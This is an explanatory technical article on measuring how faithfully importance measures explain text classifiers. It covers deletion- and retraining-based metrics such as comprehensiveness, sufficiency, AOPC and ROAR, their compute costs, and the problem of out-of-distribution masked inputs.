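# Scoring explanations of text models without human annotation: deletion-based and retraining-based metrics

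## What an automatic score for an explanation tries to measure

A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, for example film reviews into positive and negative. It reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each class. The probability of the class it picks is its confidence. Modern classifiers compute these probabilities with many millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters which words mattered. An importance measure, also known as a feature attribution method, addresses this by giving each token a score for how much it contributed to the prediction.

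*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) illustrates an importance measure with the short review "The movie is great . I really liked it ." The measure ranks "great" first and "movie" second. The top of that ranking looks sensible, but the classifier may not have relied on "great". Automatic metrics test whether it did by removing the highest-scoring tokens and recording what happens to the predictions, without a human annotator.

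Five importance measures recur in the work on text.

- Gradient computes how sharply the model's output would respond to a tiny change in each token's numerical representation.
- Integrated gradients averages such gradients along a path from an empty reference input to the real text.
- Attention takes the weights with which the model combines its tokens and treats them as scores.
- Leave-one-out removes each token in turn and records how far the output moves.
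- LIME runs the model on many copies of the text with words missing and fits a simple model to the results, whose coefficients serve as scores.

These methods often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to assumptions built into each method, such as what counts as an absent word. A user who has to pick one ranking still needs a way to check it against the model.

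### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that earlier work had often treated as one. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Suppose a classifier has learned that reviews with two full stops tend to be positive. A faithful importance measure would rank the full stops highest, but most readers would assume that was a bug. A measure that always highlights emotional words would convince the same readers but misdescribe the classifier.

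Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do damage. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from how well people work with an explanation. For example, a system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

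Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model's computation and so loses information, which means a critic can always find some input where the two differ. Since any method could be called unfaithful on those grounds, it is more useful to know how faithful a method is for a given model and task, which requires a score.

### Human-marked words as a yardstick

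An obvious way to score an importance measure is to have people mark the words that justify the correct label, called human rationales, and check whether the measure picks the same words. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets with human rationales and proposed several measures of overlap. The paper states that overlap assesses plausibility and does not establish that the model relied on those words. This is a bigger problem than careless annotation, since agreement between annotators (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1) ranged from about 0.62 to 0.85 on the six datasets for which the paper reports it.

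Annotators mark the evidence for the right answer as they understand the task, without knowing anything about the model, so their marks may not show what the model used. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would not need the explanation. Wrong predictions also need explaining, and for those the human marks support a different answer from the model's. Sarpong and Commey describe the extreme case, in which the importance measure highlights exactly the region the annotators marked but the model relies on something outside it, so the explanation is false despite perfect overlap.

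Overlap with human-marked words also changes when the model changes. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared human-marked words with gradient-based scores for several large language models before and after further training on the task. For Llama-2-7B on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the overlap score of the plain gradient method rose from 34.9 to 46.6, compared with 26.5 for randomly chosen words. The importance measure and the human marks were the same both times. The trained model had plausibly come to use more of the words people use. If so, the low overlap before training may have come from an accurate explanation of a poor classifier.

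Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, turned the comparison round and scored the human rationales themselves with automatic metrics. They used six datasets and four types of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model of 2019. Two scores figure in their results. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the marked words disappear, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only the marked words remain, and lower is better. (Carton and colleagues print sufficiency as one minus the fall; the figures below give the fall itself.)

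Human marks often did not score as well as a gold standard for faithfulness should. With RoBERTa, their average comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5. Their sufficiency was worse with RoBERTa than with the much simpler logistic regression or random forest models on five of the six datasets, although RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier.

Individual cases show several causes:

- A Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks and the annotator had marked only one. Deleting the marked words lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.001, since the other attack was still there.
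- In a fact-checking example about the release year of the album *No Way Out*, the annotator had left out the album's title. With only the marked words to go on, the classifier's confidence fell by 0.995.
- In an e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" in one sentence and is "laying down" in the other. Carton and colleagues judge the human marks adequate here and blame the classifier, which had not learned the expected rule. Confidence still fell by 0.998.
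- For a harmless comment the annotator had rightly marked nothing. Sufficiency was nearly perfect, a fall of 0.029, because this classifier predicts "no attack" even for an empty text.

Carton and colleagues address the last problem by normalizing scores by the difference between the model's confidence on the full text and its confidence on an empty one. After this correction, the rationales for harmless comments are hardly more informative than an empty text.

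The words the annotators marked often did contain the evidence, despite their poor scores. In four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate with the marked words alone than with the full text, either when tested on them directly or after training on them. Part of the poor scores must therefore come from the model or the metric rather than from annotator error. The finding supports the narrower claim that agreement with people and influence on a model are different quantities, and neither can be used to measure the other.

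Later work also suggests that faithfulness to the model and agreement with humans should be measured separately. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, kept the human marks fixed and varied the model. When given only the marked words, BERT tended to lose confidence and the newer ModernBERT tended to gain it, so the surrounding words helped BERT but hindered ModernBERT. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reports a trade-off between comprehensiveness and human agreement for explanations that highlight pairs of phrases. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, tested faithfulness by intervening on a model's internal attention components instead of deleting words, and also concluded that faithfulness needs to be evaluated separately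 from agreement with experts.

### The shared recipe

No one has a list of the words a real classifier actually used, so every automatic metric relies on a proxy. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) state the usual one, which goes back to Samek and colleagues (2017), that masking important tokens should reduce the model's performance more than masking random tokens.

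The evaluator ranks the tokens of each text by importance, removes the top share, such as 20%, and measures the model's output again. After repeating this at other removal levels, the evaluator runs a second series, removing the same number of tokens at random. The evaluator judges the explanation by the gap between the two series, because almost any text becomes harder to classify as it loses words, so a fall in accuracy or confidence means little alone.

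Suppose that "great" and "liked" are the only two words in the ten-token review that carry the sentiment. A ranking that puts them at the top removes both at a removal level of 20%. The random baseline removes both at that level in only 1 case out of 45, and even when it removes five tokens, it includes both in only 2 cases out of 9. Over many texts, a good ranking should therefore degrade the model's predictions much earlier than random removal does.

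The same review shows how a ranking can look worse than it is. If "great" and "movie" rank highest, removing the top 20% leaves "I really liked it", which is enough to recognise a positive review. The classifier may have relied heavily on "great" and still give the same answer without it, because the review contains redundant tokens, each sufficient for the same prediction. Such redundancy violates the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. Jacovi and Goldberg trace tests of this kind to that assumption, but decline to endorse it.

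### Three choices that divide the metrics

Deleting "great" from "The movie is great . I really liked it ." leaves "The movie is . I really liked it .", which is ungrammatical and one token shorter. Madsen, Meade and colleagues prefer to replace the word with a mask token, a neutral placeholder, because this preserves the length, which can itself be a clue to the class. Other methods leave the token in place and blank out part or all of its internal representation. The choice does not always matter much. Kamp and colleagues obtained similar sufficiency scores from removal and masking.

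Metrics differ in whether they retrain the model. A deletion-based metric removes tokens from texts and runs the same trained model on what is left. This tests the model of interest, but that model may not have been trained on texts with missing tokens, and its confidence may fall for that reason alone. A retraining-based metric, of which ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) is the original, removes tokens from both the training and test data and trains a new model on the altered training data. The new model has been trained on texts with missing tokens, but it is not the model whose predictions needed explaining.

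An evaluator can record the model's confidence in its original prediction for each text, or its accuracy over a whole test set. Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines are a reason to avoid accuracy, because it depends on human labels and so brings in people's judgment of what the model should have predicted. To get a single score, the evaluator can report the result at one removal level, average the results over all levels, or compute the area between the measured curve and the random baseline.

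These details can reverse a ranking. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can favor opposite explanations of the same prediction. This could happen with the ten-token review. The classifier may be as confident as before when given only "great", which is an ideal sufficiency score. It may also be as confident as before when "great" is deleted, because "liked" remains, and comprehensiveness is then zero. Highlighting "great" can mean either that the prediction depends on the word or that the word is enough for the prediction, and here only the second is true.

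Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing criteria in a common form with three parts: a set of altered inputs to compare with the original, a rule for which response counts in the explanation's favour, and a rule for combining the results. They leave out ROAR because it alters the model as well as the input. They argue that a general requirement of faithfulness does not determine these three choices, and that an evaluator has to justify each one by what the explanation is for.

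### A common job for counting costs

The metrics also differ greatly in how much computation they need. For example, an evaluator might test one importance measure on a classifier with 10,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, each 20 tokens long. The test uses nine removal levels, from 10% to 90%, so each text loses between 2 and 18 tokens. It also uses five training seeds, meaning five training runs that differ only in their random numbers.

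The sizes are realistic. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of film-review snippets, has 6,917 training texts and 1,821 test texts in the version Kamp and colleagues used. Madsen, Meade and colleagues report that its texts average about 20 tokens, and they also worked in steps of 10% with five seeds.

The basic unit of compute is the forward pass, one run of a model on one input. Gradient methods also need a backward pass, which carries the derivatives back to the input. Computing the importance scores takes some compute before any token is removed. The counts below are for one trained model, with the 50 steps that Madsen, Meade and colleagues used for integrated gradients.

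| Importance measure | Per text | 1,000 test texts | All 11,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1 forward pass | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 1,000 of each | 11,000 of each |
| Leave-one-out | 21 forward passes | 21,000 | 231,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward and 50 backward passes | 50,000 of each | 550,000 of each |
| LIME with *M* altered copies | *M* forward passes | 1,000 × *M* | 11,000 × *M* |

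A deletion-based metric needs scores only for the test texts, while a retraining-based metric needs them for all 11,000 texts because it also removes tokens from the training texts.

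## Deleting words and running the same model again

Deletion-based metrics for text grew out of a test for image classifiers. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) compared heatmap methods in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. A heatmap colours each region of an image by its importance to the classifier. They overwrote the regions with random pixel values one at a time, starting with the most important. After each step, they recorded the classifier's score for the class it had originally predicted. If the heatmap is accurate, this score should fall steeply at the start.

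They summarised the resulting curve as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

In this formula, x₀ is the original image, xₖ is the image after k regions are removed, f is the classifier's score, and L is the number of steps. The final value is the average over all images, and higher is better.

Samek and colleagues took 5,040 images from each of three datasets and removed 100 small regions, 15.7% of the image, from each one. The best method on all three datasets was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the classifier's score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. They also removed regions in random order as a baseline. On one dataset, gradient-based heatmaps had a lower AOPC than this baseline, which the falling scores alone would not have shown.

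Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, applied the test to text. Their classifier sorted posts from 20 internet discussion groups by topic with about 80% accuracy. They deleted words by replacing the numbers that represent them with zeros. They used the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 tokens, and tracked accuracy instead of the classifier's score.

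They ran two experiments. In posts that the classifier got right, they deleted the words with the highest relevance to the true topic first, and accuracy fell. In posts that it got wrong, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first. If those words had misled the classifier, deleting them should correct some of its mistakes. LRP did best in both experiments. Squared gradients beat random deletion in the first but had less effect than random deletion in the second. A squared gradient cannot be negative, so its lowest scores mark words that hardly matter, whereas the lowest LRP scores mark words that count against the topic. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the "least important" words are those that hardly matter or those that count against the topic.

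### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues turned these curves into two standard scores for the ERASER benchmark. Both use the model's confidence, so they need no correct labels. Let p be the probability of the class that the model picks for the full text x, and let T be the top q% of its tokens. Then, at removal level q:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without T)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(T alone)

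High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency suggest a better explanation. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model was more confident in its prediction without the tokens that supposedly drove it.

The evaluator has to choose how many tokens count as the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to take as many tokens as human annotators marked on average in that dataset. The other, which became the usual choice, is to average over five levels:

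average comprehensiveness = 1/5 × Σ [p(x) − p(x without T)], summed over q = 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50

Average sufficiency has the same form, with p(T alone) as the second term. DeYoung and colleagues call both averages AOPC scores, following Samek. They set the levels as percentages because average text length in their datasets ranges from 16 tokens in e-SNLI to 4,761 in a collection of clinical trial reports. Three of the five levels are at or below 10%, which gives extra weight to the top of the ranking.

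The divisor varies between papers. The formula in DeYoung and colleagues' paper divides by six, because it follows Samek in counting a step with nothing removed. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, divide by five. For comprehensiveness, the extra step adds nothing to the sum, so dividing by six lowers the score by a sixth. For sufficiency, the extra step, taken literally, is an empty text, on which confidence may fall a lot. The choice of divisor doesn't change which of two explanations of the same prediction scores better, but it makes published scores hard to compare.

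ERASER's first results include both scores for a classifier that adds another network on top of BERT. The random scores are averages over ten runs.

| Importance measure | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
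| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME scores best in every column. Attention on e-SNLI is unusual because the two metrics give opposite results. Removing its top tokens hurts the model's predictions slightly more than removing random ones (comprehensiveness), but keeping only its top tokens hurts them more than keeping only random ones (sufficiency). Reporting only one metric would therefore make attention look either slightly better or worse than chance on this dataset, depending on the metric.

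### A worked example

Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that "The movie is great . I really liked it ." is positive, and an importance measure ranks "great" first and "liked" second. The review has ten tokens, so this example omits the 1% and 5% levels, which come to less than one token. The confidences in this table are invented.

| Level | Top tokens | Confidence without them | Fall | Confidence with only them | Fall |
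|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | great | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 20% | great, liked | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 50% | great, liked, really, movie, it | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | **0.45** | | **0.09** |

Comprehensiveness is (0.15 + 0.55 + 0.65) / 3 = 0.45. Deleting the top-ranked words removes nearly half of the classifier's confidence on average, so the prediction depended on them as a group. The score doesn't measure their separate contributions. Most of the drop comes when "liked" is deleted along with "great", which could mean that "liked" matters more or that either word is almost enough without the other. Swapping the two in the ranking would change only the 10% row. Some of the drop may also occur because "The is . I ." is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, rather than because evidence was removed.

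Sufficiency is (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.09, so a few words restore almost all of the classifier's confidence. But the classifier may have relied on other words when it processed the whole review, and a different few might have worked just as well. Sufficiency also looks good for any explanation if the classifier tends to predict "positive" whichever words it is given.

Because comprehensiveness is an average, it hides the shape of the curve. A ranking that produced a drop of 0.45 at every level would get the same score as this one, even though it put the decisive word first. The 0.45 also has to be compared with a random baseline. If removing random words produced an average drop of 0.40, the ranking would have added very little. The highest possible score also varies across texts and models.

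Rounding can change the scores of short texts. If the evaluator rounds 1% and 5% up to one token, the fall of 0.15 enters the average three times and comprehensiveness drops to 0.33. If the evaluator rounds them down to zero tokens and still counts them, it drops to 0.27, or to about 0.23 with a divisor of six. ferret, a software library for explaining text models, avoids the repetition by skipping any level that selects the same tokens as the one before. It also lets the user choose between deleting tokens and masking them. A report should state these settings, because in this example they change the score by up to a factor of two even when the classifier and the explanation stay the same.

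The evaluator must also measure confidence in the same class throughout, as Shanklin and colleagues state in their formal version of comprehensiveness. With two classes, a confidence of 0.40 in "positive" means 0.60 in "negative", so the prediction has changed at the 20% level. An evaluator who recorded the confidence in whichever class now scored highest would get 0.80, 0.60 and 0.70, and a comprehensiveness of only 0.25. This mistake would lower the explanation's score for identifying words that changed the prediction.

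### Counting changed decisions

Some metrics record only whether the predicted class changes, not how confident the model is. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed items from the top of a ranking until the decision changed, and reported the fraction removed. A lower fraction indicates a better ranking. In the worked example, the decision changes after two of the ten tokens are removed, so the fraction is 0.2.

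Ideally, one would compare this with the smallest set of tokens that changes the decision. But the review has 1,024 possible subsets of tokens, and a text of 20 tokens has more than a million, too many to test routinely, so Serrano and Smith compared several rankings with each other instead. They set attention weights to zero in the model's last attention layer and rescaled the rest. For ten of the 16 models whose tokens carried information about their context, a ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than a ranking by attention on more than half of the test texts. This is good evidence against attention as an explanation, since the decision could be changed with fewer removals than the attention ranking needed.

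The measure fails when the decision never changes. Chan and colleagues point out that a classifier that calls an empty text positive may keep calling a positive review positive even after every word is deleted. Serrano and Smith left such texts out, while Chan and colleagues give them a fraction of 1, the worst possible score. If 80 texts in 100 change class after losing an average of 20% of their tokens and the other 20 never change, the average score is 0.20 under the first rule and 0.36 under the second. The score also depends on how close the text was to the boundary between classes. In a two-class task, a fall in confidence from 0.52 to 0.49 counts as a changed decision, but a fall from 0.95 to 0.51 does not.

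Results can also differ greatly between datasets. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) used ordinary attention weights to choose which tokens to remove. On average, they had to remove 28% of the tokens to change decisions about long hospital records and 88% for tweets about drug side effects. These figures are not enough to conclude that attention explains the hospital model three times as well.

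Chrysostomou and Aletras also used a test that takes less computation, in which they removed only the top token and counted how often the decision changed. It seldom did. On ordinary models, the best of three attention-based rankings changed 24.1% of decisions on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, whose texts are short, and between 4.3% and 10.3% on the four other datasets. Serrano and Smith had earlier found much the same with whole sentences. In 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, the decision stayed the same both when they removed the sentence with the most attention and when they removed a random one. They suggest this is partly because texts are redundant. For example, a question about sport may signal its topic in several sentences, any of which is enough.

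Suppose a simplified classifier is 95% confident in "positive" whenever "great" or "liked" is present, and 40% confident when both are missing. If a text contains both words, removing just one of them leaves the confidence at 95%, and so does removing "movie", which the classifier ignores.

A perfect ranking and a useless one therefore get the same result on a test that removes only the top token. Removing the top two tokens distinguishes them if the perfect ranking puts "great" and "liked" in the first two places. *Towards Transparent AI*, a 2025 survey of explanation methods for language models, interprets a low rate of changed decisions as a sign that the top-ranked token was not decisive. That is correct for this classifier, but it doesn't show a fault in the ranking, because no single token in the review is decisive.

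Sun tests whether the model's decision changes when the top k portions of the text are removed or kept, scores each result 0 or 1, and averages the scores over every possible k. This version of sufficiency measures how often the decision stays the same, so a higher value is better, the reverse of ERASER's convention.

### Correlation and monotonicity

Rather than testing the top of the ranking, an evaluator can test every token and ask whether the importance scores match the effects. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, describe a toolkit called AIX360 that includes such a test. It replaces the most important feature with a neutral value, records the probability of the original class, restores the feature and moves on to the next. The score is the correlation between importance and probability with its sign reversed:

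score = −ρ(importance, probability after removal)

If removing important tokens leaves low probabilities and removing unimportant ones leaves high probabilities, the score is close to 1.

This correlation test favours leave-one-out, which gets its scores from the same single-word removals. Those scores fall by exactly as much as the probabilities after removal rise, so leave-one-out gets a perfect 1 on any model (unless every removal has the same effect). In practice, the test measures agreement with leave-one-out. ferret measures this agreement explicitly, with a score that compares an explanation's ranking with the leave-one-out ranking.

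Redundancy is therefore as damaging here as in the top-token test. For the simplified classifier, removing any single token leaves the confidence at 0.95, so all the probabilities are equal and the correlation is undefined. Another weakness is that ρ is the ordinary Pearson correlation, which depends on the sizes of the importance scores as well as their order, so two measures can rank the tokens identically and still get different results.

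Monotonicity restores features instead of deleting them. The AIX360 version starts with every feature at a neutral value and restores those that favour the prediction, from least to most important. The probability of the predicted class should rise at every step. Arya and colleagues note that this expectation holds if the features are independent, which words in a sentence rarely are. For example, whether restoring "not" raises or lowers a sentiment classifier's probability can depend on whether "good" has already been restored.

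As a yes-or-no test, monotonicity can be both too strict and too lenient. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied it to BERT, RoBERTa and two models that also use document layout. The result was usually 0, because a tiny dip anywhere on the curve is enough to fail. They could hardly distinguish the 13 explanation methods with it and judged it unsuitable. But on the simplified classifier, the probability never falls when a word is added back, so every order passes, even a random one, as long as the test allows flat steps. Chan and colleagues use a softer version that correlates importance with the probability at each step. It tolerates small dips but still needs a measurement for every token.

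### Deletion and insertion curves

Image researchers often report the area under a curve instead of the area over it. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two such scores in *RISE* (2018). For the deletion score, they remove pixels from most to least important and compute the area under the probability curve, so lower is better. For the insertion score, they start with a heavily blurred image and restore the pixels in the same order, so higher is better. On a standard image classifier, their method scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME.

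These scores are closely related to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In the worked example, the average confidence after deletion is (0.80 + 0.40 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.50, or the original 0.95 minus the comprehensiveness of 0.45. The average confidence with only the top words present is about 0.86, or 0.95 minus the sufficiency of 0.09. For one text, with the same levels, the two pairs of scores must rank explanations identically.

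Deletion and insertion scores do not subtract the classifier's original confidence, so they can disagree with scores that do when compared across texts. If the original confidence is only 55%, the area under the deletion curve may be small even for a poor explanation. An evaluator who compares these areas between two sets of texts may mostly be comparing the classifier's original confidence on each set.

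Deletion and insertion also test the model on different kinds of input. Early in a deletion curve the input is still close to the original, while an insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred input that looks nothing like real data for the first several steps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for this reason. It also reports that sharply focused heatmaps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion, so the choice of curve can determine which explanation method scores best.

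The starting background can also create false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas, which a classifier may mistake for a balloon. To reduce this effect, they start insertion from a blurred image. For deletion, they replace pixels with a plain colour, because good classifiers can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. With text, the corresponding choice is between an empty string and a row of mask tokens.

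### One text and one deployed model

None of these scores requires a second model or a correct label, and comprehensiveness requires no other texts. If a customer questions a prediction, the operator of a deployed classifier can therefore score the explanation for it by running the classifier on a few shortened copies of the text. Chan and colleagues see this as one of the main uses of faithfulness metrics, and suggest that a fast metric could check explanations while a system is running. Retraining-based metrics cannot be used this way because they replace the classifier.

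Word deletion can compare explanations of the same model, but Arras and colleagues warn in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) that it is unsuitable for comparing different models. They deleted up to 50 words from each post given to three similar networks. The two networks that read words in groups of two or three lost accuracy faster than the one that read each word separately. Arras and colleagues think this happened because a missing word also made its neighbours harder to interpret, so the faster loss is weak evidence about which network had the better explanations.

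### What deletion costs

Comprehensiveness at nine removal levels takes ten forward passes per text, one on the full text and nine on the shortened copies. A common test set of 1,000 texts with 20 tokens each therefore requires 10,000 passes and no training. Sufficiency can reuse the full-text passes, so it adds 9,000. A single random ordering adds another 9,000.

| Test | Passes per text | 1,000 test texts |
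|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, nine levels | 10 | 10,000 |
| Sufficiency, reusing the full-text pass | 9 | 9,000 |
| One random ordering | 9 | 9,000 |
| Top token changes the decision | 2 | 2,000 |
| Smallest fraction that changes the decision | 2 to 21 | 2,000 to 21,000 |
| Correlation | 21 | 21,000 |
| Monotonicity | up to 21 | up to 21,000 |

The counts in the last three rows include the full-text pass and grow with the length of the text. On film reviews from the website IMDB, Chan and colleagues needed about 193 passes per text for correlation or monotonicity, about 79 for the smallest fraction, and five for comprehensiveness at ERASER's five levels (they do not count the full-text pass). They also found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency distinguished real explanations from random ones better than the decision-change tests did, so the extra passes for the smallest fraction add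 little.

Repeating the random baseline can take more computation than the score. Ten random orderings, the number DeYoung and colleagues used, would take 90,000 passes in the common job. Removing a random 10% of the tokens is the same as keeping a random 90%, so with levels from 10% to 90%, the same runs can serve as the baseline for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which saves a little computation.

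Producing the explanations requires additional compute. Integrated gradients takes far more compute than the 28,000 forward passes needed for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and one random ordering combined. With attention, nearly all the compute goes to the evaluation.

The amount of computation grows quickly for larger jobs. Saifullah and colleagues removed 1% of the features at a time, which takes about 100 passes for each full curve. Some of their models also labelled every word in a document separately. Each label has its own ranking and therefore its own order of removal, so the curves could not share passes. With large language models, even a single pass takes a lot of computation. For this reason, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of models with some of their attention layers removed, limits comprehensiveness and sufficiency to five levels and 200 randomly chosen texts per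 dataset.

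## Why a text with missing words can mislead the model

Deletion-based metrics run a trained model on texts unlike its training data. A review with half its words masked is out of distribution for a sentiment classifier trained on whole reviews, so the classifier's confidence may fall no matter which words are missing.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, raised this objection to deletion tests on images. When accuracy falls after deletion, an evaluator cannot tell from the fall alone whether the deleted pixels carried information the classifier needed or the altered image is simply unlike the images the classifier was trained on.

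Their own experiment suggests that the second cause can have a very large effect. They overwrote a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a constant colour. A standard image classifier scored 76.68% accuracy on the original images and 0.5% on the altered ones. New classifiers trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information for most of the original accuracy, and the first classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

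A random baseline does not fully solve this problem. Once random removal cuts accuracy to 0.5%, even a perfect ranking can bring it at most half a point lower, so the scores no longer distinguish a good ranking from a random one. Removing fewer words allows a larger gap, but one ranking can still leave texts that are less familiar to the model than another ranking does, even when both remove the same number of words.

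### The reply that the cause is clear

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem but disagree about why. They argue that if an evaluator removes words from a text and the same model becomes less confident, the removal unambiguously caused the drop. Training on such texts might have changed the result, but it would have produced a different model.

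Their stronger argument is that the model's output on a text unlike any in its training data depends little on those data. It depends much more on the random seed, which sets the model's initial parameters and the order of its training texts, and on design choices such as how strongly training penalises large parameters. But people who read that "great" was important expect to learn how the model came to treat "great" as evidence, which should depend on the training data and the training algorithm.

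An explanation built from such outputs is "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for one that conveys a different kind of information than people expect. A metric built from these outputs has the same problem. Comprehensiveness is supposed to measure whether the removed words mattered, but a score that depends on the seed partly measures the seed's effect instead.

Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier for single words. Suppose someone trains BERT on a sentiment dictionary, where every input is one word labeled positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, an evaluator replaces it with the mask token, so the altered input is a single mask token whatever the original word was. BERT learned to fill in masked words during pretraining, but no dictionary entry contains the mask token, so the classifier never learned from the sentiment data what to return for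 it.

In a hypothetical example, two copies of the classifier, trained with different seeds, are both 95% confident that "great" is positive and "awful" is negative. Given only the mask token, the first copy could return 90% positive and the second 10%.

| | Fall when the mask replaces "great" | Fall when the mask replaces "awful" |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 |
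| Second copy | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |

The copies' outputs match for both real words, but "great" appears unimportant for the first copy and decisive for the second. The effect should be weaker in longer texts, where the remaining words still influence the output. Hase and colleagues leave it to future work to establish how strongly seeds and design choices affect explanations in practice.

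### A lean towards one class

In this example, each copy leans towards one class whenever information is missing. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) study this lean, which they call missingness bias, in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. In their example, a brain-scan classifier correctly returns "tumor" for a whole image but returns "healthy" when irrelevant regions are blacked out, although the tumor is still visible.

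To measure the bias, they remove parts of each input at random and compare how often the classifier picks each class before and after:

missingness bias = Σ q(c) × ln[q(c) / p(c)], summed over all classes c

Here p(c) is the share of whole inputs that the classifier assigns to class c, and q(c) is the same share for altered inputs. The bias is zero if the shares stay the same. If a classifier calls 50% of whole reviews positive but 90% of masked reviews, the bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. This classifier would tend to give positive reviews low comprehensiveness and negative reviews high comprehensiveness, however good their explanations were.

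However, some of the shift may be justified. If a classifier calls 60% of whole reviews positive, and that is also the true share, its best guess for an empty text is always "positive". The formula then gives ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51, even though the classifier has made no mistake. A high value is therefore more worrying at low removal levels, where most of the evidence is still in the text.

### Five ways to take a word away

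How unfamiliar a text becomes depends partly on what takes the place of the missing words. Hase and colleagues compared five replacement methods:

- **Attention mask.** The word stays in the text, but the model's attention weights for it are set to zero, so no other token can draw on it. The remaining words keep their positions.
- **Marginalising.** A language model proposes likely words for the gaps, and the classifier's predictions are averaged over several completed texts.
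- **Mask token.** The neutral placeholder takes the word's place.
- **Cutting out.** The word disappears and the text becomes shorter, as in DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER scores.
- **Zero vector.** Zeros replace the numbers that represent the word inside the model.

They tested these methods on BERT and RoBERTa with two datasets, SNLI (the sentence pairs on which e-SNLI is based) and SST-2 (a two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank). For each combination of model and dataset, they trained ten models with different seeds. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Four of the methods removed the same information from the same texts, so a difference in accuracy between them should reflect how well the model handles the replacement.

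The attention mask and the mask token did best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 percentage points for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.48 points for RoBERTa on SNLI, with the SST-2 results in between. On SST-2, zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens for BERT, and cutting words out was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa. A plausible reason is that the models already process similar inputs, since pretraining uses mask tokens and the attention mask routinely hides the padding that fills up short texts.

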